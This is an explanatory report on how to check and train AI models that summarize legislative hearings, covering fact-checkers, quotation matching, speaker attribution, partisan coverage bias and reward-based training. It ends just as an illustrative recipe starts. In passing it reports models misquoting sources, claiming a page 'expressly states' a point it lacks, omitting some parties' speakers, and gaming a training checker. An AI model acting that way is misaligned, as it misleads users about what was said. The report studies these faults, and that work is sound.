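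### How often checkers agree with people

Benchmarks for this task are fairly recent. MeetingBank (2023) paired automatic transcripts of city council meetings with summaries. TofuEval (2024) added human labels for errors in summaries of those meetings and of broadcast interviews, but its excerpts are short, at most about 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding (2024) used three language models to judge whether long answers were supported by a supplied document.

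TofuEval's labels are now part of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. A checker's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims it approves and the share of unsupported claims it catches. Guessing scores 50, and so does approving every claim, which would score much higher on ordinary accuracy because most of the claims are supported.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the best published average on the benchmark was about 79.5 in mid-November 2026. Their own system scored the same. It combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree. They sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its predictions so that others can check the score. A version of MiniCheck scores 77.4, so progress has been slow.

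The averages hide large differences in behavior. The table gives Hobbs and Hinson's results for their system and for two of its component models used alone.

| Checker | Council claims: supported approved | Council claims: unsupported caught | Interview claims: supported approved | Interview claims: unsupported caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.1% | 72.7% | 91.3% | 58.1% |
| Reader A | 97.3% | 64.7% | 97.7% | 47.1% |
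| Reader B | 97.3% | 60.7% | 96.9% | 43.0% |

All three catch fewer errors in interviews than in council meetings. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested 11 general-purpose models without examples, and all of them also scored lower on interviews. A hearing follows formal procedure like a council meeting, but five minutes of hostile questioning is probably closer to an interview, so the council figures may be too high for hearings.

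The best model judges still seem accurate on longer conversations. Zhou and colleagues compared seven models with human labels on 2,625 claims, using conversations of up to 32,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 87.1, while GPT-4o scored 77.4. However, the test mixed long meetings with short chats, and a three-hour hearing would be longer than any conversation in it.

*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* uses five collections, including council meetings and European Parliament debates. Two annotators rechecked 741 decisions by an older open model acting as judge. The annotators agreed well with each other (kappas of at least 0.79), but the judge agreed with them less on faithfulness (about 0.6). In 87 to 94 percent of the cases where both annotators disagreed with the judge, the judge had accepted something they rejected, so a faithfulness score from such a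 judge is probably too high.

The apparent ceiling near 80 may come partly from labeling errors. LLM-AggreFact includes some of the data that Zhang and colleagues examined, and a checker loses points when it catches an error the annotators missed.

### Checking quotations

A program can check a quotation without using a language model. It searches the transcript for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. This check is necessary because models often misquote. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) asked models to extract parents' own words from ten interviews. Of DeepSeek-V3.2's quotations, 95 percent were verbatim, compared with 46.9 percent of GPT-5.4's and 40.6 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. Ignoring punctuation raised the last two figures to 59.4 percent each.

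Asking a language model to confirm a quotation is risky. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested how accurately models checked whether a cited page supports a legal argument. In 92 percent of the hard cases where GPT-5 wrongly accepted a citation to a passage quoted word for word, the quoted words weren't on the page. Models often wrote that the page "expressly states" the point.

A simple search can be too strict, though, because writers legitimately shorten quotations. *GRACE* (2026), a project on Canadian law, sorts quotations into tiers by how well they match the source. It accepts quotations that are identical to the source, those that are identical once formatting and punctuation are ignored, and, below these, those assembled from separate fragments that all appear in the source. It rejects the two lowest tiers, which are quotations with at least half but not all of their fragments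 in the source, and unsupported quotations.

Quotations assembled from separate fragments are often fine for a statute, where a section's opening words apply to each paragraph under it. In a hearing, they could join the start of one answer to the end of another. A checker should accept an assembled quotation from a hearing only if the fragments come from the same answer, an ellipsis marks the gap, and the omission doesn't change the meaning.

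The official text and the audio also differ. One might have "U.S." where the other has "United States". In *TimeStampEval*, McCammon (2025) worked on matching quotations from the Congressional Record to automatic transcripts of House and Senate floor audio. Exact search works for verbatim quotations. For the rest, McCammon used approximate matching to narrow the transcript to a short passage, then asked a language model to find the quotation in it. Compared with giving the model the whole transcript, this raised accuracy by 4 to 50 percentage points and cut the average cost of a correct answer from about 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. McCammon had artificially altered the quotations used in these tests.

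Approximate matching can also accept a quotation that is missing a "not". The program should therefore list every word that differs between the quotation and the transcript, and send any difference in a negation, number or name to someone who can watch the video.

### Speakers, questions and context

A summary might say "Lund said that a third of inspector jobs were vacant" when someone else said it. A check that looks only for the vacancy figure would miss this error. The checker has to confirm the speaker separately, so each transcript passage must keep its speaker label. It should also keep the question before it, so that the checker can distinguish what a witness asserted from what a member asked.

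General-purpose AI models are unreliable at checking summaries against transcripts. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan et al., 2026) labeled errors in summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, and tested whether models could detect one type of error at a time. In balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%, GPT-5 scored 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73% at detecting statements attributed to the wrong speaker. At detecting speakers' claims presented as fact, GPT-5 scored 78% and Claude 57%. On changes of meaning, which include questions rewritten as statements, GPT-5 scored 55% and Claude 52%. The researchers think this is partly because their annotators were stricter than the models. Newer models may do better, but hearings are harder than these conversations, which had only two speakers.

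Hobbs and Hinson's system has a fixed rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. Such a rule could make many mistakes on a hearing transcript, since a witness may say "a third" where the summary has "33 percent". The rule should first convert both numbers to the same form, then check that they refer to the same thing. The website summary that turned CRS's 3 percent into an accuracy rate would fail the second check, even though the number matches.

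Finally, the checker should read each quotation in context. It can show a language model the quotation alone, then the same quotation with the question and full answer it came from, and ask whether the meaning changes. The Democratic leaders' use of Leavitt's "main priority" remark would pass a verbatim search but should fail this test.

### When the transcript is wrong

These checks assume the transcript is correct. If speech recognition gets a name wrong, the checker will pass a summary that copies the error and may flag one that uses the right name from the witness list.

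Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, ran five automatic transcription systems on the same telephone calls. Where a caller compared something to soap operas, one system produced "soap all barage" and another "hope operas". Even the human transcript had a small mistake in that sentence. *PUBLICSPEAK* (2025), a study of local government meetings, found that software sometimes invented text, especially from clips of about one second. Using segments of about 30 seconds reduced the problem. If a summary quotes invented text, checking the quotation against the transcript won't reveal the error, because the two will match.

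Software also has to work out who is speaking. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026) found that a standard tool for dividing council recordings by speaker was 89 percent accurate. Most of its errors occurred when people talked over each other and it merged their speech into one segment. Partisan clips often show this kind of exchange, so the speaker labels may be least reliable in the passages that users ask about.

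Identifying speakers adds more errors. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, had a language model infer speakers' names from automatic transcripts of California council meetings. Where both the model and a human labeler gave a name, the last names matched 74 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches were real names attached to the wrong stretch of speech, which are harder to notice than the few names the model made up.

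To compare a witness's testimony across several hearings, software must recognize the witness's voice in each one. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) measure this in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* by counting wrong, missing and added words and dividing by the number of words spoken. Words attributed to the wrong person count as errors, and each person must keep the same label across all recordings. Their own system did best, with about 47 errors per 100 words, and the next best had about 55. The recordings were of office meetings and dinner parties where people often spoke at once, and each was made with a single microphone. Committee rooms should be easier because members usually have their own microphones.

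Many of these errors won't affect the gist of a summary. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) points out that a language model can compensate for some mistakes in a transcript. The model can't do this as safely for quotations and attributions, where the exact words and speaker matter. To check these, someone can compare two independent transcripts, match names against the witness list and the committee's members, and identify each member from what the chair says when calling on them. If the transcripts still disagree, someone has to watch the video.

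### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose that 5 percent of the claims in an assistant's summaries are wrong. A checker catches 80 percent of the wrong claims but also flags 10 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 claims:

- 50 are wrong, and the checker flags 40 of them.
- 950 are good, and the checker flags 95 of them.

It flags 135 claims in total, and only 40 of those flags, about 30 percent, are right. If p is the share of claims that are wrong, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of good claims that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

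cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

An assistant should recheck each flagged claim against the passage rather than delete it, because more than two flagged claims are correct for every one that is wrong. The claims that pass are much more reliable, since only 10 of 865, or 1.2 percent, are wrong.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on meetings, between 1.8 and 7.4 percent of claims were unsupported, depending on the model, so 5 percent is a realistic error rate. At that rate, if errors are independent, 46 percent of 12-claim summaries would contain at least one.

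Flags are right more often on benchmarks than they would be in use, because benchmarks contain more errors. In the council data, 19 percent of claims are unsupported, and about 60 percent of the flags from Hobbs and Hinson's full system are right. If only 5 percent of claims were unsupported, with the same catch and false-alarm rates, 24 percent of the system's flags would be right, compared with 56 percent of Reader A's. The two have almost the same balanced accuracy on council meetings, so the choice between them depends on whether missed errors or false alarms do more harm.

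A second checker helps if it makes different mistakes. In the example above, suppose an independent checker with the same error rates reviews the 135 flagged claims. It would flag 32 of the wrong ones and nine or ten of the correct ones, so about 77 percent of the claims flagged twice would be wrong. But the pair would miss 18 of the 50 errors instead of 10. Two language models are also unlikely to be fully independent.

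### What a perfect score leaves out

Claim-by-claim checking starts from the summary, so it can't find what the summary omits. The summary "Hale asked whether the agency had paid claims on unplanted land, and Ortiz said that it had" scores 100 percent, even though it leaves out the rest of Ortiz's answer, just as Hale's clip does.

Such omissions are common in summaries of long meetings. Zhou and colleagues also measured completeness, the share of a conversation's key facts that a summary includes. On meetings, GPT-4o's claims were 97.6 percent faithful, but its summaries included only 36.5 percent of the key facts. GPT-5's summaries included 80.7 percent, with almost the same faithfulness. A checker that scored only faithfulness would hardly distinguish between the two models.

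Omissions can reverse the impression a debate leaves. Cunningham and colleagues constructed an example in which only a quarter of the arguments about a proposal favor it. A summary that drops the opposing arguments makes the proposal look uncontested, even if it reports the rest correctly. To catch this, a checker has to start from the transcript and list what the summary should have included.

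## How can one tell whether a summary represents all sides of the proceeding fairly?

Here is another summary of the fictional crop insurance hearing:

> The subcommittee held a two-hour hearing on crop insurance. Rep. Hale asked whether the agency had paid claims on unplanted land. Its administrator, Dana Ortiz, said it had paid them in error and had recovered most of the money.

The transcript supports every sentence of this summary, so it would score 100 percent in a claim-by-claim check. But it leaves out Rep. Lund, a minority member, and Ortiz's answer that a third of inspector jobs were vacant. The House Administration Committee's majority was similarly selective with real quotations when it published three exchanges from the hearing on CRS and AI, all with Republicans.

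One lopsided summary is weak evidence that the assistant that wrote it is biased. Suppose ten members from each party take one turn each, and the summary has room for three turns. A program that chose three at random would take them all from the same party 21 percent of the time. Researchers therefore look for inclusion bias, a systematic tendency to leave out some speakers or parties more than others, which shows up only over many summaries. If an assistant picked only majority-party turns at five such hearings in a row, chance would be a poor explanation, because random choice would do that about once in 77,000 tries.

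### Rebuilding each speaker's contribution

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) gave a language model a finished summary and a speaker's name, and had it list the issues, positions, arguments and proposals that the summary attributed to that speaker. They then compared the list with the original speech. If the summary had left the speaker out, or credited the speech to somebody else, the list would be empty or wrong.

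For a debate with n speeches, the score is

(1/n) × Σ BERTScore(s_i, r_i)

Here s_i is a speech, r_i is its reconstruction, and BERTScore is a standard measure of how similar two texts' words are in meaning.

A toy debate shows why the comparison has to be made speaker by speaker. John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table gives scores for four summaries of this debate. ROUGE-2, another standard measure, counts the two-word sequences that a summary shares with its source.

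| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole text | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Swapping two names leaves many of the word pairs intact, while a paraphrase breaks nearly all of them. BERTScore handles synonyms better, but when it compares whole texts, it counts an opinion as present no matter whom the summary attributes it to. Both measures therefore rank the fair paraphrase last.

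Scoring speaker by speaker ranks the two bad summaries lowest, but the paraphrase scores only 0.06 above the swapped version and well below a summary that reuses the speakers' own words. The method is therefore better for comparing groups of speakers across many summaries than for judging whether any one summary is good.

The researchers applied it to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 people from seven party groups. They chose old debates because they needed official translations to test for language effects, and the Parliament later stopped publishing them. Five models wrote 2,000 summaries. A sixth model did the reconstructions, and three experts checked a sample of 30 and judged them 96 percent accurate.

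Speaking order affected how well the summaries represented a speaker more than language did. The two Claude models represented early speakers best. Two small open models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored the end of the debate and left out many people in the middle. GPT-5 showed the least bias by speaking order. The published regression coefficients imply a score for Claude Sonnet 4 of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for someone halfway through and 0.22 for the last.

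At a House hearing, senior members usually speak first and the parties alternate. A summary that favors early speakers would therefore mostly leave out junior members, and would probably affect the two parties about equally.

Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this bias, and GPT-5's scores fell throughout the debate. Breaking the task into steps did help. The model first summarized each speech under fixed headings, then merged all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals before writing the final summary. For Sonnet 4, the implied scores became 0.38, 0.26 and 0.28, so some of the gain in equality came from representing the first speaker worse.

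A shorter version, which skipped the merging by theme, was less reliable. According to the paper's coefficients, it made Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favor late speakers even more.

Speakers of less common languages were represented less accurately than English speakers, even when the models worked from official English translations, and the stepwise method mostly didn't help. The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers had few speeches in the rarest languages, and the software that compared each reconstruction with the original speech works less well in those languages.

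The Claude models gave fuller accounts of speeches from left-of-center groups. Phi-4 did too, but only once the stepwise method had stopped it from ignoring most of the debate. The gap was mainly in how much of a speech the summary included. The models didn't clearly attribute false statements to right-wing speakers, but the two faults are hard to separate because a summary can't misquote a speaker it leaves out.

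This is the best available evidence of partisan inclusion bias in summaries of proceedings, but the party comparison adjusts for when people spoke and not for their language or the length of their speeches. If right-wing members gave shorter speeches, or more often spoke languages that the models handle badly, those differences would explain some of the gap, rather than politics.

### Reasons for and against

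A summary can mention every speaker and still fail to convey the argument. In a 2026 paper on computational argumentation, Cunningham and colleagues represented each debate as a network in which members' arguments support or attack either the provisions under discussion or other arguments.

Every provision starts with a strength of 0.5, and every argument starts at 0.2. Two arguments on the same side, with strengths a and b, combine to a + b − ab, so each extra argument adds less. If the two sides' combined strengths differ by d, the provision's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5d when the support is stronger and falls to 0.5 − 0.5d when the opposition is.

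Suppose a bill would end insurance for fields planted late. Three members give separate reasons against it and one gives a reason for it. If the bill starts at 0.5 and each reason has a strength of 0.2, the opposition comes to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 and the support to 0.2, so the bill's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2), or about 0.36. A summary that reports only the supporting reason raises this to 0.6, and its readers would wrongly think the bill had more support than opposition.

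The researchers propose five measures. The table gives the scores of two summaries of one European Parliament debate, one by Claude Sonnet and one by the smaller Claude Haiku.

| Measure | What it checks | Sonnet | Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument relevance | Share of arguments that connect to some provision | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Pro-con ratio | Share of the arguments about a provision that favor it (0.50 on average in the debate itself) | 0.52 | 0.65 |
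| D-preferability-consistency | Share of provisions that stay acceptable or stay unacceptable | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Balance-consistency | Share of provisions that stay on the same side of 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| ε-accuracy | Share of provisions whose strength stays within a set margin, here 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

A provision is "acceptable" in the technical sense used here if it belongs to a set of arguments that don't attack one another and can answer every attack from outside, and the set can't be enlarged without breaking those rules. The scores in that row are perfect only because no provision met the condition.

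Balance-consistency was lower still in another debate, at 0.26 for Sonnet and 0.19 for Haiku. All four summaries had BERTScores between 0.82 and 0.84, which did not reflect these differences. Sonnet's average pro-con ratio also looks nearly perfect in both debates, which suggests that errors in opposite directions canceled out.

One provision called for continuing the Better Regulation program, an effort to improve EU rules. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Haiku's summary kept three arguments for the provision and one against, while Sonnet's kept five for and six against. Sonnet's summary passes the ε test but fails the balance test, because 0.47 and 0.54 are on opposite sides of 0.5. The ε test is fairer when a debate was close.

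The network is less reliable than these numbers make it seem. Human coders agreed on 76.6 percent of the argument pairs they classified, and Haiku, which built the networks, was right on 68 percent. Some of its choices are hard to defend, such as counting a member's statistics on global inequality as an attack on the Better Regulation provision, which has little to do with them. The method also needs a proposal to argue about. A markup or a floor debate has one, but for an ordinary hearing somebody would first have to write down the questions in dispute, and the wording could favor one side.

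### A section for every party

Another approach is to design the summary to represent all sides from the start. *Who Speaks Matters* (Tritella, Pozzi and Palmonari, 2026) describes ParliamentRAG, a system that uses 40,416 speeches to answer questions about the Italian Chamber of Deputies.

The system searches for passages on the user's topic and for speeches by members who signed related bills. When it ranks the results, it gives some weight to covering all ten parliamentary groups. It then picks the member of each group with the most expertise on the topic and writes one section per group. If it finds nothing for a group, it reports that. The language model leaves a marker for each quotation instead of writing it, and the software copies the words from the transcript.

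ParliamentRAG's developers compared it with NotebookLM on 15 topics. They told NotebookLM to cover each group too. For each topic, they gave it about 150 relevant passages chosen by ParliamentRAG's search, mixed with about 150 less relevant ones.

| | ParliamentRAG | NotebookLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of groups quoted | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Share of groups with their own section | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Share of quotations that were exact | 1.00 | 0.95 |
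| Experts' rating of source coverage (1–5) | 4.64 | 4.39 |
| Experts' rating of answer quality (1–5) | 4.04 | 4.30 |
| Experts' overall satisfaction (1–5) | 4.24 | 4.27 |

Six political journalists, parliamentary staff and analysts rated the answers without knowing which system had written each one. None of the differences in their ratings was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. ParliamentRAG's clear advantage is in quotations, which are exact by design, but a plain instruction did almost as well on coverage.

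That seems to contradict the European Parliament study, where an instruction had no effect, but "give equal attention to all speakers" is vague, and those debates averaged about 25 speeches each. A demand for ten named sections is easier to follow, and anyone can see if one is missing. A similar instruction for a congressional hearing would require entries for the chair, the ranking member, each witness and the other members of each party.

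When a summary gives each party a fixed section, one well-credentialed member can speak for the whole party, making a split party look united. Tritella and colleagues also draw on speeches from many sessions. That suits questions about a party's position, but it could put last year's remarks into a summary of yesterday's hearing. An assistant summarizing one proceeding should limit its search to that date.

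### Swapping the parties

A paired test changes only the speaker's party, so it can separate the effect of party from that of everything else about the speech, which the European Parliament study couldn't fully do.

Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, tested news summarizers by swapping politicians' names. They took 157,648 articles that mentioned Donald Trump but not Joe Biden, and 85,952 that mentioned Biden but not Trump, replaced one name with the other (or with Obama's or Bush's), and summarized both versions. The three models that wrote in their own words named Trump less often than the other presidents in the same stories. Those models are obsolete, but one finding is still a useful warning. Most of the summarizers tied Biden to the title "Vice President" even in articles from 2021, when he was president. This difference in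 how they treated the two men comes from outdated knowledge, with no obvious favoritism, and Zhou and Tan declined to call their results anti-Trump.

AI companies now run similar but larger tests on chatbots. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays supporting each party's health policy. A grader model checked whether both answers had similar depth and evidence, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the chatbot refused. On similarity of depth and evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66.

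The grader was a Claude model. GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts 92 percent of the time, while human raters agreed 85 percent of the time in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says the two graders differed most over Llama 4, so Llama 4's low score is the least certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in a later run of the test, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The improvement came on requests for funny political stories and for persuasion, which have little to do with summarizing.

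OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) asked about each of 100 topics in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason. The older model o3 had the worst average, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. One-sided coverage was among the three most common faults.

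Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. But the two sets of questions weren't exact counterparts, so the liberal ones may have been more provocative. OpenAI also left out answers that used web search, which an assistant would use to answer most questions about a recent hearing.

Neither company's test used a hearing, but adapting the idea is fairly easy. Take a transcript, give the members invented names, and summarize it twice, with the party labels swapped the second time. For each member i, let w_i(R) be the share of the summary about that member when the label is Republican, and w_i(D) the share when it is Democrat. Over n members, the effect of the label is

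(1/n) × Σ (w_i(R) − w_i(D))

What the members said, when they said it and how long they took are the same in both versions, so they can't explain a difference between the summaries. If Hale gets 40 percent of the summary as a Republican and 34 percent as a Democrat, the Republican label raised his share by six percentage points. The tester should run each version several times, because two summaries of the same transcript also differ by chance. The tester should also compare verbs and corrections, since a summary can give a member the same amount of space but change "said" to "claimed".

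The party labels must be believable. A member who spends five minutes attacking a Democratic president will sound like a Republican under any label, so dull subjects such as crop insurance work better for the test.

In a second version, one user pastes Hale's clip with Hale's caption, and another pastes Lund's clip of the same exchange with Lund's caption. If the assistant can find the full transcript, both users should get substantially the same account.

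A model can pass all these tests and still write poor summaries. For example, if it leaves out every junior member of both parties, swapping the party labels won't change the summary, so that test won't reveal the omission.

### What share is fair?

Measuring bias in space or coverage requires some idea of the right share, and the reasonable candidates disagree. Suppose a committee has 11 majority and nine minority members. Nine from the majority and three from the minority attend, and each takes five minutes. The nine make two points between them, with much repetition, and the three make three separate points. A 200-word summary could divide its space in these ways:

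| Standard | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 100 words | 100 words |
| Members on the committee (11 to 9) | 110 | 90 |
| Speaking time (45 minutes to 15) | 150 | 50 |
| Separate points made (2 to 3) | 80 | 120 |

Equal space is the easiest standard to check, and it stops a majority that controls the agenda from also controlling the summary. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces the idea to the principle of correcting undeserved inequalities. That principle may not apply here, since the majority won its advantage in an election. Equal space also works badly with many parties. In Italy, it would give the smallest of ten groups as much room as the largest.

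Dividing space in proportion to each party's number of members reflects the election result but not what happened at the hearing. A party would get extra space for six members who were absent.

Dividing a summary in proportion to speaking time gives the reader something close to what a viewer would have seen, and nobody has to judge whose remarks mattered. Researchers call this kind of standard proportional representation. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) describes a looser standard, borrowed from rules against discriminatory hiring, which requires only that no group suffer an adverse impact. The paper doesn't recommend any one standard for all uses. Huang and colleagues measure equal and proportional shares separately.

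Dividing a summary's space by speaking time rewards repetition. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) makes this objection and proposes measuring coverage instead. A sentence such as "Seven majority members asked about late payments" covers seven turns. The paper's standard, Equal Coverage, is that a turn's chance of being covered shouldn't depend on the speaker's party. In the example, two sentences could cover all nine majority turns and three could cover all the minority's. Both parties would then have full coverage, even though the minority got more words.

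Weight of argument is the standard that serves the reader best, because it puts the most consequential material first regardless of who raised it. Counting separate points is a crude substitute, since one point may matter more than four others combined. Weight is also the hardest standard to audit, because someone has to decide what is consequential, and a biased model will tend to judge its own side's points more consequential.

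An assistant should probably still select by weight, while its developer checks each party's coverage over many hearings and runs the swapped-label test to see whether the label causes any gap. When one side barely took part, the assistant can say so even in a short summary, for example, "Only three of the 12 members who asked questions were from the minority."

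## How could a model be trained to summarize proceedings faithfully?

A developer could train a model on past hearings and reward it for summaries that match the record and cover both parties. Researchers have tested most parts of this training separately, on news articles, medical conversations, chat messages and factual questions. Nobody appears to have published a test of the whole task, in which a model starts with partisan clips and learns to find the hearing they came from.

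Instructions are cheaper than training, but in the earlier experiments on equal attention and abstention they worked only some of the time.

### Fine-tuning on checked summaries

In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts a model to imitate example summaries, so the model also learns their mistakes. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used XSum, a popular collection of BBC articles that treats each article's opening sentence as its summary. Earlier research found that the rest of the article supported only 20 percent of these summaries. A committee majority's "top takeaways" could be just as bad to train on, because a model would learn the misleading headings along with the accurate quotations.

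One remedy is to filter the examples before training. Roit and colleagues removed every XSum summary that an automatic checker couldn't trace to its article, which left 60 percent of them. After training on the rest, 75 percent of the model's summaries passed the same check, up from 64 percent. The share that human raters accepted rose only from 27 to 31 percent, which is within the margin of error.

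In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, then trained it on the most accurate answer to each. The share of claims that a checker could support rose from 45 to 56 percent, but the average number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. A model trained this way to summarize hearings might become more accurate partly by leaving out the minority's points.

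The mix of training examples also matters. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* trained one model on five collections of meetings, two of which (city councils and the European Parliament) held about 95 percent of the text. Giving each collection an equal share of the training text improved results on the three small ones, with little loss on the two large ones. Models trained on one small collection alone did worse than the untrained model. A developer with thousands of congressional transcripts and only a few dozen from a state legislature should therefore train on both together and repeat the state transcripts.

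### Training on pairs of summaries

Preference training shows the model two summaries of the same source and teaches it to favor one. For the fictional crop insurance hearing, the chosen summary might say that the agency had recovered "most" of the money and the rejected one "all" of it. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimizes

−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

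Here c is the chosen summary and r is the rejected one. The model being trained gives a summary probability π, and the original model gives it probability π₀. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from the original. The loss falls as the chosen summary gains probability relative to the rejected one.

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes a way to make such pairs without human labels. Each model wrote two nearly identical summaries of an article, and two imperfect checkers scored them. The researchers kept a pair only if both checkers preferred the same summary, which excluded 27 to 37 percent of pairs. Training with only one checker sometimes made the newer models' summaries less factual.

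The full method helped every model, but the weakest gained most. On XSum, the score given by a separate checker rose from 61.9 to 86.6 for BART, an old summarization model, and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. The best models of late 2026 might therefore improve little at making claims their sources support, though they could still have much to learn about searching for the record.

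Ye and colleagues also tested three models trained on people's general preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and this training lowered the factual scores of all three. Raters who choose the better summary overall may reward detail and fluency and miss a wrong fact, so anyone collecting human judgments of hearing summaries should ask about accuracy separately.

Developers can also make the rejected answers on purpose. *TrueBrief* (2026) pairs faithful summaries with versions that contain added errors. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), the chosen answer is an honest refusal whenever the model lacks the tool it needs. The same design could teach a model to prefer "I found only one clip" to a confident account of a hearing it never found.

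### Reinforcement learning with a checker

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Roit and colleagues used an entailment model, which estimates whether the article supports the summary. Their reward was

(1 − α) × entailment score + α × closeness to the original model

The second term discourages the model from producing odd text that happens to score well. With α at 0.1, the checker accepted 95 percent of summaries, up from 64, and human raters found 57 percent fully supported, up from 27. The summaries became about four words shorter and reused more of the article's wording. This was an important early result, but those models are obsolete and most of their summaries were a single sentence.

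Later work mostly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average.

The closest work to summarizing hearings comes from medicine. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to turn doctor-patient conversations into clinical notes. GPT-4o first listed the claims in each conversation. The reward combined precision (the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports) with recall (the share of the conversation's claims that the note includes). Precision rose from 84 to 90 percent and recall from 65 to 69. On a second set of conversations that the model hadn't trained on, precision rose from 89 to 91 percent and recall from 65 to 70.

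The same scoring method supplied the training reward and measured the result, so the gains probably look larger than they are. When GPT-5 compared notes written before and after training, it chose the later ones more often for completeness and brevity, but chose each about equally often for factuality.

*Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studies chats with several speakers, where models often credit a statement to the wrong person. Adding a reward for following written principles raised the share of supported claims from 69 to 84 percent. GPT-5 scored only 61 percent on the same checker, far below its faithfulness in the earlier tests on long meetings. The data and checkers differ, but a gap this large suggests that the chat study's checker may partly measure style.

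Their principles would also need to change for politics, because they give 30 percent of the weight to inferring unstated attitudes and motives and only 20 percent to faithfulness. A model trained on them might explain why a senator asked a question when the record contains only the question.

### Rewards for citing and for abstaining

Training can also reward a model for citing passages that support its claims. *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, has a judge rate each claim 1 if the cited passage fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. An uncited claim scores 0 if it needed a citation. In *MCite-RL* (2026), adding citation rewards improved the model's performance on both the kind of material it was trained on and other material.

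*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the work that a passage from a scientific paper cites. The model can take up to five actions and earns credit only for naming the right source. Finding the hearing that a clip came from is a similar problem, although a committee's video is harder to search than a database of papers.

To teach a model to abstain when unsure, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. On one benchmark with retrieved documents, a small Llama model's wrong answers fell from 43.5 to 19.4 percent, and its right answers rose from 48.8 to 56.6 percent. When "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer, the trained model was right more often (60.3 percent), but it almost never abstained and was wrong 39.5 percent of the time.

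Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining earns zero. A model with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average by guessing, so it should guess only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, it should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. With k = 3, the threshold is 75 percent, which seems more suitable for telling a user what a politician said.

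*KARL* (2026) found that rewarding abstention can also lead a model to abstain on nearly everything early in training and never recover. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such failures mathematically, and its fix resembles a method that scores the confidence a model reports along with its answer. All this work concerns complete answers or refusals. A gap statement inside an otherwise useful summary is harder to reward, and the recipe that follows only suggests one way to do it.

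### An illustrative recipe

Nobody has tested this recipe, and its weights are arbitrary.

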